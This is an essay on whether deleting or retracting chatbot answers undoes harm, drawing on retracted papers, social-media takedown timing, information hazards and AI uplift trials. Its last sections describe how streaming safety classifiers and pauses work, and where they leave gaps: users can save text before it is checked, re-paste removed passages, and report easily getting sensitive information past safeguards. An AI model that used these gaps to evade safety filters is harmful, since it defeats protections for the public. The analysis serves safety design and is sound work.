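Laura Kurek, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites (*Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*). That is reassuring for someone reading a random article, but a reader of an affected page has no way of knowing that it needs correcting.

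### Language models as readers

Retracted papers also reach language models, through training data or searches for sources. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. For 125 of the papers, no model identified the retraction. When a model did label a paper as retracted, it often gave the wrong reason.

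These were fairly small models without web access, and stronger ones have come out since. A chatbot with web search can look up a paper's status, though it may not do so. The models also did much better when the warning was part of the text. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts.

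Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that speed makes the continued use of retracted research more serious. Science corrects itself over months to decades, while an AI research system can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before a correction arrives. The system also can't discount a retracted paper if nothing in its input mentions the retraction.

Developers could try to remove the withdrawn claim from the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to stop giving the original answers to one set, and tested it on both. With one method, exact answers from OLMo 3, a small model, fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on the others. The training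 had mostly suppressed answers to particular questions, and the model could still produce the claim when asked differently.

Another method removed more, reducing a small Llama model's exact answers to 33% on the training questions and 13% on the others. But it also removed knowledge that was meant to stay, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%.

### When generated articles become sources

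A false claim can also survive because models write it into new articles, which other models then read. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with 12 factual claims and four models. In each round, two AI writers produced short articles from a packet of sources, more of which gave the false version of the claim than the true one. From the third round on, Liu split the simulation into two branches, one in which the packet included the previous round's articles and one in which outside material replaced them.

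By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles in the branch that reused its own articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other branch. But the number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. The writers increasingly reported it as something other people were saying, which kept all its details available to the next writer.

These changes are small, and one model, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. Most articles already contained that claim before any reuse, because it appeared throughout the packets.

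Liu's other experiment is closer to removal. Liu replaced the false detail in articles from an early round with something vague and left the rest alone. One article had placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington, and the edited version said only that most posts "place it in one location". A model that read the edited article still wrote "Houston", because the other sources in its packet named the city. Across the 12 claims, the edit made almost no difference. When the detail stayed in, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles in one run and 36 in the other. The count was 36 of 48 in both runs when Liu took it out.

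Nobody told the models that the claim was false, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a correction. It is a fair test of deleting one copy while others remain. This could also happen within a single conversation if a user quotes a chatbot's answer in a follow-up question and the service then deletes only the original. The model could still read the claim in the user's message.

### How much of this applies to a chatbot

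Journals and chatbots differ most in how quickly they retract. Studd and colleagues were not surprised that the notices failed, because the trials had had five years to become embedded in databases and later work. A safety check that runs behind a streaming answer finishes in seconds, probably before the user has quoted the answer or told anyone about it.

A chatbot service also has a record of who received the answer, so it can put a correction where the answer appeared. A journal's notice has to pass through several databases to reach readers the journal can't identify. The chatbot user also usually has little to repair. Someone who learns about the toxin before eating the rice can throw it out, while a researcher correcting a medical review would have to redo the analysis and persuade a journal to publish the result.

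For these reasons, a correction that appears in the chat window straight away probably has more effect than retractions have on citations, which is close to zero. An email that arrives after the user has put the answer into a finished report may have about as little effect as a retraction, because that user is in much the same position as the authors whom Avenell and colleagues wrote to.

The comparison with journals supports silent deletion less. Silent deletion also works better when it is fast, but it doesn't warn users to stop relying on the output, as a retraction notice does for a paper. It does have one advantage over the journals' practice, because users can't go back and copy out a detail, whereas a researcher can reread a retracted paper at any time.

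Knowing who read an answer doesn't help correct it for the people that reader has passed it on to. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of 161 articles that cited papers discussing one retracted paper's methods or results. Of these, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A reader could check every reference in those 23 articles and not find the retraction. The flatmate who hears about reheating rice is in the same position, because the correction goes to the person who asked.

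## How much happens before the removal

Removing a text can't prevent what has already happened. Let F(t) be the share of some outcome, such as people reading the text, copying it or acting on it, that is complete by time t after the text appears. The share is out of the total that would have happened if the text had stayed up. Removing the text at time τ can prevent at most 1 − F(τ) of that total.

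Suppose a chatbot's answer would eventually lead 100 people to eat old rice, none of whom would have eaten it otherwise, and 70 have eaten it by the time the answer is removed. F(τ) is then 0.7. Removal can prevent at most 30 of the 100 meals, so S, the share of harm undone, can't exceed 0.3 for this action. S will be lower if some of the other 30 people remember the answer and eat the rice anyway.

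### Removed posts on Facebook

Social media is a good place to measure F(t) because anyone can track the likes, comments and shares on a public post. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts that 2,551 American news publishers made between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021, and identified 10,811 that were later removed. They couldn't see who had removed each one. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, for instance, told them that it takes down its own posts once a missing child is found. But most removals followed a similar timetable across publishers, which suggests that Facebook was responsible for them.

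Posts gained 90% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) within 30 hours. In the three weeks to January 3, which the researchers treated as a normal period, 3,843 posts disappeared after a median of about 21 hours. The researchers used the way engagement built up on surviving posts from the same pages to estimate that removal had prevented 21.2% of the engagement these posts would otherwise have received.

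A simple curve gives almost the same answer. If the engagement still to come shrinks by the same proportion every hour, and 10% is left after 30 hours, the share left after t hours is 10^(−t/30). After 21 hours, that is 10^(−0.7), or about 20%.

Later removals achieved much less. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, Facebook announced new rules, and from January 12 it seems to have applied them to older posts. Removals of individual posts rose from 183 a day to 575, which made Facebook look much more active. But removing a post that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented only 0.6% of its predicted engagement, because nearly everyone who was going to react to it had already done so.

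Because 1 − F(τ) is a share, it doesn't show how many people a removal affects. In the normal period, removal prevented 22.0% of engagement with viral posts and 20.5% of engagement with other posts. That averaged 7,289 reactions, comments and shares per viral post and 151 per other post.

The 21.2% estimate is based on daily checks, which could miss posts that Facebook removed within a few hours and couldn't detect posts it blocked before publication. For the posts the checks did catch, the estimate is probably too high, since a post could have stayed up for as long as a day after it was last seen. Engagement is also only a rough measure of how many people read a post, because many read without reacting.

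Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, repeated the exercise with posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*, the study covered 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, which the researchers checked every two or six hours, depending on the language. A typical post took three hours to reach half of its engagement. Most of the removed posts were spam of some kind, so the result may not hold for political falsehoods, but it is close to the earlier result. Edelson blamed a mismatch between "a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation".

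### Why a simulation gives higher figures

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, found that fast removal could work much better than this. They used platforms' reports to the European Union to estimate how long posts that the platforms had labeled illegal stayed up in 2024. The average delay ranged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube, with Facebook at 31.

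In a simulation of illegal posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts, removal after an average delay of less than nine hours reduced the spread of these posts by roughly 95–100%. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw an illegal post and the number of views both fell by about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, removal hardly reduced the amount of illegal material in people's feeds.

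The one-day figure is nearly three times what Goldstein and colleagues estimated for posts that lasted about a day. Some of the gap comes from the way the delays vary. In the simulation, an illegal post has the same chance of removal at every step, so an average of one day includes many quick removals, with about 22% of posts gone within six hours. Most of the posts in the Facebook data lasted much closer to a day. On the simple curve above, removing every post at exactly 24 hours prevents 16% of engagement. If the delays vary as they do in the simulation, with the same average of 24 hours, removal prevents 35%. (Real posts gain engagement faster than this at first and more slowly later, so both figures are rough.)

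The way posts spread probably explains much of the rest. Simulated posts pass from follower to follower on a network built from Twitter data, so early removal keeps a post from reaching anyone further along the chain. The simulation leaves out recommendations from outside a user's network, which could spread a post faster. It also deletes a removed post from every feed at once and leaves out screenshots and re-uploads. The 60% is therefore an estimate of what removal could achieve under favorable conditions, and the Facebook studies are a better guide to its actual effect on posts that stayed up for hours.

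Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between a complaint and a decision, according to Truong and colleagues, so much of the long delay seems to come before anyone has flagged the post. The delay in F(τ) starts when the text appears, so a chatbot company that deletes an answer within an hour of discovering the mistake may still be several days late.

### A chat with one reader

A removed Facebook post may have thousands of potential readers who haven't seen it yet, while a private chat usually has one reader, who is waiting for the answer. A filter that runs a few seconds behind the text can still remove some of it unread, but most people can finish a short answer within a minute. After that, F for first readings is close to 1, and deletion can only prevent that person from rereading the answer.

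Rereading is fairly common, at least among researchers. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analyzed logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. Of the people who used it to generate reports, 50.5% went back to an earlier one, as did 42.1% of those who used it to find papers. The median time before a return visit was four to six hours. A faulty report deleted within an hour would therefore be gone before most of these visits, which could matter if the reader needed to look up an exact figure. But users of a research tool have more reason to return than someone asking an everyday question.

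Copying is harder to prevent because it happens sooner. There seems to be no published figure for how often or how soon people copy or share a chatbot's answers. Cyberhaven, the security company behind the *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), counted 38.1 million movements of data into and out of AI chat tools at its customers' workplaces in June 2026. But that total combines uploads, downloads and pasting in both directions, so it doesn't show how often people copy answers out.

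The nearest large measurement comes from human-written answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions. The site recorded every copy command on its pages for two weeks and found that one in four visitors to a question copied something within five minutes (Stack Overflow, 2021). They copied from blocks of code more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text, so the rate is probably lower for chatbot answers that contain no code. A chatbot company could collect the same data about its own answers, since web browsers let a page detect when a user copies text.

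In a laboratory study of chatbot users, the people who relied most on wrong answers also copied the most. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people tasks to do with a chatbot instructed to make plausible mistakes. In one task, planning a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot gave false details such as wrong admission prices. In the minute-long stretches of activity typical of people who kept many of the errors, users copied and pasted five or six times, often taking a whole paragraph. People who kept few errors typically copied and pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

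These people had 15 minutes for the task and were told to use the chatbot, so the counts don't measure how often people copy in everyday use. They suggest that the average copying speed could be misleading, because if the least careful users copy first, a deletion after one minute will mostly affect people who were more likely to catch the error anyway.

### Copies the service can't reach

Once a user has pasted an answer somewhere else, deleting the original doesn't prevent later uses of the copy. This is one reason 1 − F(τ) is only an upper limit. It also makes copying matter more in a chat than on Facebook, where removing a post at least keeps it from new readers.

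Code copied from Stack Overflow can remain in software after the original has been revised. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, found outdated versions of Stack Overflow code in 2,109 of 11,479 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the revisions were unrelated to security, but 43 projects lacked a fix for a known security problem.

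In January 2012, code from a Stack Overflow answer entered Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program. The code had a flaw that could let an attacker read confidential data. Someone fixed the answer in March 2021, but the flawed version was still in the program when the researchers checked.

In the 43 projects, an average of 1,060 days passed between a developer adding the flawed code and a comment on Stack Overflow warning about it. By then the developer may have forgotten where the code came from or moved to another job. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) reports that developers had fixed the code in only 34 of the 287 GitHub files that contained vulnerable code from Stack Overflow.

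Stack Overflow can't write to these developers because it doesn't know who copied what. A chatbot company can write to its user, but whether that is worth doing depends on what the user has done in the meantime.

### A dose in minutes and a report next week

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a child with a fever, and the answer is twice the correct dose. The parent reads it and gives the medicine right away. Now suppose an analyst asks how large a market is, pastes the chatbot's false figure into a draft and sends the finished report to clients a week later. The table gives invented values of F for many such parents and analysts.

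| Time since the answer appeared | Parents who have given the first dose | Analysts who have pasted the figure | Analysts who have sent the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 95% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 days | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 8 days | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A correction after ten seconds could prevent all the wrong first doses. After five minutes it could prevent at most 40%, and after an hour at most 5%. Silent deletion after five minutes would probably prevent fewer than 40%, because a parent who is already measuring out the medicine has the wrong dose in mind.

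But people usually take a medicine more than once. If the child is due a dose every six hours for two days, that makes eight doses, and a notice that arrives an hour after the first can still keep the other seven from being doubled. The notice can also tell the parent to call a poison control center, which may limit the harm from the dose already given. Deleting the answer does neither, and the parent may go on giving the double dose from memory.

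With the report, almost all the copying is over within five minutes, while the harmful action is days away. Deleting the chatbot's answer after an hour leaves the false figure in every draft. A notice can still work two days later, when 95% of the reports are unsent, but only for analysts who see it and correct the draft:

Share prevented = (1 − F(τ)) × (share who see the notice in time) × (share of those who act on it)

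If 60% see the notice before sending the report and 80% of those correct the figure, the notice prevents 46% of the false reports (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). With silent deletion, almost none would correct the figure, because an analyst who notices the gap in the chat has no reason to change the draft.

A company can raise the middle term by emailing the notice as well as posting it in the old conversation, which many users will never reopen. Even among Asta's users, about half didn't go back to an earlier report. The notice should also repeat the false figure so that the analyst can search the draft for it.

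By the eighth day most of the reports are with clients. An analyst who learns of the error at that point can still write to them, which is worth doing if they haven't yet used the figure to make a decision. But contacting clients takes more effort than changing a number in a draft, and the emails about retracted trials led to few corrections of finished medical reviews.

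## Hazardous technical information

Hazardous technical information is accurate, usable knowledge that helps someone cause serious harm, such as instructions for making a poison. The reader to worry about is one who means to use it, whereas the people who asked about rice, fever medicine and market size didn't want the mistakes in their answers.

A correction would not help here, because the text has no error to point out and the reader wants what it provides. Unlike the person with the leftover rice, someone who plans to poison a relative doesn't share the company's wish that nobody gets hurt, so a retraction gives them no reason to stop. Removal can therefore help only if the reader hasn't kept the information.

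Readers are right to believe the text, so S (the share of harm undone) has to be measured by what they do rather than what they believe, or by a safer measure such as how far they get with a harmless version of the task. "Uplift" is researchers' term for the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task that comes from using an AI system.

### Why disclosure is hard to reverse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named this kind of risk, defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known, which suggests to dangerous people that it is worth their time.

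Biosecurity researchers have taken up the concept of an information hazard because their field used to focus mainly on materials. A government can lock up vials, count them and notice when one goes missing. With an information hazard, according to *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, the spread of knowledge itself changes the threat. A company can delete its own copy of a text but can't take back the reader's copy.

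Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise scientists to consider the hazard before they do the work. They warn that secrecy imposed late can backfire, because a dispute over whether to release something publicizes it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. Deleting a passage in a private chat causes no public dispute, but the reader still learns that the passage set off a filter.

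"Information Hazards in Biotechnology" (Lewis et al., 2019) recommends disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. Deleting an answer after the user has read it tends to disadvantage good actors more. Someone planning to harm people with a poison has every reason to save the answer immediately. A nurse who asked about the same poison to treat a patient probably just reads the answer, expecting it to be there later.

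Withholding information from everyone can also cause harm. In 2013, researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin and that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins neutralized it.

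### What survives one reading

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. According to one statement from the case, reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic conceptual secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. That is probably a little over a hundred words, or about half a minute of reading, and a physicist who understood those lines would not need to see them again.

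Readers remember gist much better than details, and an idea like this is all gist. If a chatbot shows one to a reader who can use it, S for a later deletion is likely to be close to 0.

A long procedure depends on quantities, sequences and conditions. A reader who has spent a few minutes on twenty steps will probably forget or garble some of them, and a garbled number can ruin the result. So deletion could undo a good part of the harm if the reader didn't save the text. But remembering the gist, such as that a certain kind of step exists, can help the reader recover the details, because knowing what to search for may have been the hard part.

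A reader who expects the text to be deleted can photograph the screen. A reader who uses the model through their own app can have the app save the text, because in asynchronous streaming the service sends text to the app before checking it. The readers most likely to lose a long procedure are therefore those who hadn't planned to use it.

### When part of a procedure is enough

The harm a partial answer does depends on how its parts combine. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper on filters for this kind of material, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot gives a non-expert significant uplift only under demanding conditions. Its information must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert can't check it. It must also help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed and specific.

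An appendix gives a simple model of this. The user must complete N steps in sequence. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the user has an answer as detailed as an unrestricted model would give, 50% if the answer has half that detail, and 5% otherwise. If every answer is fully detailed, a 50-step process succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50).

The researchers then suppose that filters are in place and that a user is as good at getting past them as the best of the people Anthropic had invited to try. This user gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. For a 50-step process, the chance of success falls by a factor of about 100,000. The protection is much weaker for short processes. On the same assumptions, the chance of success for a ten-step process falls by a factor of only about eight.

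Sharma and colleagues built the model for filters that block text, but it adapts easily to an answer that is retracted partway through. Suppose the answer gives full detail for every step of a ten-step procedure, and the reader keeps k steps and has nothing useful on the others. The chance of success is then 0.95^k × 0.05^(10−k).

By contrast, if an output lists ten unrelated software flaws that each let an attacker rob a different company, each flaw the reader keeps contributes a tenth of the total harm.

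| Items the reader keeps, out of ten | Harm if every step is needed | Harm if the items add up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 50% |
| 1 | Practically none | 10% |

(Harm is a share of what the complete answer would cause.)

Losing one item undoes 95% of the harm if every item is needed, but only 10% if each item adds to the harm separately. It is worse still when the items are ten ways of doing the same thing, because any one will do. The first item then causes most of the harm, and a filter that cuts off the other nine prevents little of it.

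The 5% figure in the table holds only if the reader has no other source for the missing step. If a library book supplies half the detail, the reader's chance of completing that step is 50%, and the harm is 53% of the full amount. If another chatbot supplies all the detail, deletion does not reduce the harm.

By the same arithmetic, a short passage can matter a lot to one reader and hardly at all to another. Someone who already has nine of the ten steps and reads the tenth goes from a 3% chance of success to 60%. Someone who starts with none and reads one step also becomes 19 times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still about two in a trillion. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that a puzzle piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. A classifier given only the answer can't determine which pieces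 the reader already has.

Sharma and colleagues stress that their model is an illustration. It leaves out that real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, and that a user who fails at one can often ask what went wrong and try again. The last omission matters most for removal, because a reader who can keep asking may recover a missing step.

### What AI adds for a novice

If an AI answer doesn't help a novice, deleting it can undo little harm. Several recent trials measured how much AI helps, but none included a group that lost access to the answers after reading them, so at best they provide the denominator of S.

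Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks that together stand in for building a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, which ran without their safety classifiers.

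Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before failing, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

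The result may mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to convey in text. But the AI's advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with choosing materials, a step that could be done entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a high rate for novices. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the same trial run today might well find more uplift.

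Novices gain a great deal from AI on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that also had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares these results with those of Hong and colleagues and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

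Planning on paper falls somewhere in between. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and some started with the search engine and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools each person had used.

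The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on some measure, in both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard, and biological weapons showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. The developers then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

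The experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as equal to an expert's, yet the trial found no material uplift for chemical plans. So an answer can alarm a classifier or a chemist and still add little to what a search engine offers. An answer could also look harmless and add a lot, because nobody carried out the plans and the grades are guesses about what would have happened.

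Deleting a chatbot's answer also prevents very little if the reader can put the same question to another chatbot. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant, but the comparison is relevant to deletion because it tests how much help one model gives beyond what a reader could get from another.

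The people in these trials also used AI for much more than a single answer. In the laboratory trial they averaged 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over the study if they attended every session. One retracted answer would have been a tiny part of that help. Being able to keep asking questions probably matters more to a novice than any single answer.

There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with experts. This gap matters because the table above suggests that an expert who lacks one piece of information could gain the most from something read once.

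### Documents that governments tried to take back

In the *Progressive* case, the U.S. government tried to contain technical information that several people could already piece together. Howard Morland, who wrote the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb, said that all of it came from unclassified sources. The government replied that combining them had revealed something secret, and in March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.

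The block lasted about six months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how it ended. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, explained the secret in another letter, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

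In the same case, the government did try to retract information. During the dispute, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the report in the public domain. The information was legally secret again, but people had already read it, and Morland used it to correct his article a month after publication.

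The government had acted sooner in a case nearly thirty years earlier. In 1950 it objected to a *Scientific American* article about the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. If none of those copies had reached a reader, this was equivalent to blocking an AI output before the user sees it.

In 2006, the US government posted a large archive of captured Iraqi documents online so that the public could help examine them. Some of the documents described Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts complained that these included guidance on building a bomb, and the government closed the site in November, after *The New York Times* asked about the complaints. Closing the site kept new visitors out but didn't remove the copies that earlier visitors had saved. There seems to be no public record of how many copies were saved or of anyone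 using them.

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies also withdrew maps and other public information about sites such as power plants and dams. The research organization RAND later examined 629 federal datasets of this kind in *Mapping the Risks* (2004). It judged that fewer than 6% could be useful to an attacker and that fewer than 1% were both useful and unavailable elsewhere. Removing the great majority would therefore have done little to hinder an attacker. But the datasets mostly contained facts about places, which an attacker can often check in person, so the percentages don't apply to instructions for making a weapon.

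None of these episodes led to a known attack, which is weak evidence about how dangerous the documents were. Morland's article evidently did not lead many countries to build hydrogen bombs, since it is disputed whether any country has built its first one since 1979. As Warren pointed out, building one takes a large industry as well as a design. The same record is much less reassuring about hazards that someone could make in a kitchen after a few purchases.

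### The objection that it is all public anyway

Some people would say that this discussion exaggerates what a chatbot can give away, and there is good evidence that most of the material is already in libraries and on the internet. While Morland's article was still under the court's order, *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter Joe Manning spent a week in public libraries on assignment and produced an article on thermonuclear weapons, according to a speaker from the magazine's side recorded by MPR (1979). In the laboratory trial, participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

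The reply is that finding the right material takes skill. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) granted that some of the information in Morland's article was public, but said Morland still had to tell the relevant from the irrelevant and make the right guesses. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but saw a danger that it could give a country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited a French team in the 1930s that left an elementary point out of its equation for a nuclear chain reaction, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

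Lewis and colleagues add that the answer depends on who the dangerous readers are. A few sophisticated ones will find an easily discovered fact themselves, so publishing it changes little. But if there are many unsophisticated ones, most of them might never have found it on their own.

A chatbot can also troubleshoot a failed attempt from the user's description or photo, whereas a textbook only describes how the procedure should go. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on lab inexperience as a barrier, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If they are right, a little help with failed attempts could make misuse much easier.

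Removing hazardous technical information after the user has read it does little to undo the harm, whether or not the information is public. The user can find public material again, and may permanently remember a short piece of rare material. Deletion helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere, too long to remember and not yet saved.

### What removal can still do

Stopping an answer before it is complete has the greatest benefit. If a filter interrupts a ten-step procedure at step five and every step is needed, the reader is missing half of it. The benefit comes from blocking the remaining steps, so leaving the first five on the screen does not reduce it. The benefit also depends on the order of the answer, because a chatbot that begins by summarizing the decisive idea has already revealed the most hazardous part.

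Removing the passage from the conversation's history can make follow-up questions harder. If the model no longer has the text, a user who asks why the fourth step failed has to supply that step again, which gives the filter another chance to catch it. This matters because a non-expert needs help with most of the questions that come up. Clearing only the screen doesn't have this effect, because the model still has the text. But a user who saved the passage can paste it back in, so the service has to check what users write as well as what the model writes.

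Removal probably works best on people who were never going to use the information. A teenager who asks about a poison after watching a crime drama and gets too much detail has no reason to write it down. Once the text is gone, the teenager will forget most of the details, and nobody else can find them later in the chat history, whether a friend in a worse state of mind or someone who has stolen the laptop. The harm prevented per reader is tiny, but these readers must greatly outnumber people who intend to poison someone. A short, dull notice suits them because a dramatic one would draw attention to the information, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

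Removing an answer can also prompt someone to review the account. Deletion doesn't stop a determined reader, but the flag that triggered it lets the company see who asked, what they saw and what else they have been asking. A reviewer can then see whether a question about a toxin is part of a nurse's routine work or one of many related questions over a month, which a classifier scoring a single answer can't do. The company can close the account or, in a serious case, contact the authorities. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes Anthropic's account of five worrying cases in which scientists were using Claude for biology research, and notes that Anthropic blocked them although no law required it to.

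The company can review the account without removing the text, and a visible removal may hinder the review. A reader who sees an answer vanish knows it was flagged, and can open a new account or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees the questions.

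## Blocking before display compared with removal after it

With blocking before display, the remaining harm depends on how much harmful text the check misses. The drawbacks fall mostly on other users, who wait longer and sometimes lose a good answer.

### Holding the answer, releasing it in chunks, or stopping it

The simplest design holds the whole answer until the check is complete. The user never sees an answer that fails, but has to wait for the model to finish writing before seeing any of an answer that passes. At 50 words a second, a 500-word answer takes ten seconds to write.

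Releasing the answer in checked chunks shortens the wait to the time it takes to fill and check one chunk. At the same speed, the default 50-character chunk for Bedrock's agents fills in about a sixth of a second, and NVIDIA's default 200-token chunk fills in about three seconds. But small chunks give the classifier less context, and a chunk that looked harmless may turn out to be the first half of something harmful.

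A service can also score the answer at every token and stop the stream the first time the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's output classifier this way. They trained it to predict at each token, from the text up to that point, whether the complete answer will be harmful. A separate classifier reads the user's request and can block it before the model writes anything.

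With this design, the user keeps whatever appeared before the stop, so it matters that harmful output is stopped early. This is difficult because many openings are ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If a classifier stops the output there, it cuts off the overview, but waiting for more text may expose the procedure.

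Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, treat blocking before display as a forecasting problem. They took partial answers to harmful requests, had four models write 16 continuations of each, and had another model rate how harmful the completed answers were. Then they trained their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict the average rating for each partial answer. An opening whose continuations are usually harmless gets a low score, even if the answer it came from turned out to be harmful.

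### Pausing for a second check

OpenAI added a pause to this design with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how it works in Sol and Terra, the two more capable models:

1. While the model writes, classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
2. If their pattern suggests that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user.
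3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the stream resumes.

OpenAI uses the pause for higher-risk cases. All three models also have a more conventional check. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model reasons about them and can block the answer.

According to OpenAI's help page, users of its coding tool, Codex, see a notice during the pause that the request needs additional safety checks. Then either the answer continues or they see "This content can't be shown". Oversensitivity in the first classifier is tolerable because most of its false alarms only delay the answer. There seems to be no published figure for how much text people have typically read when the pause begins.

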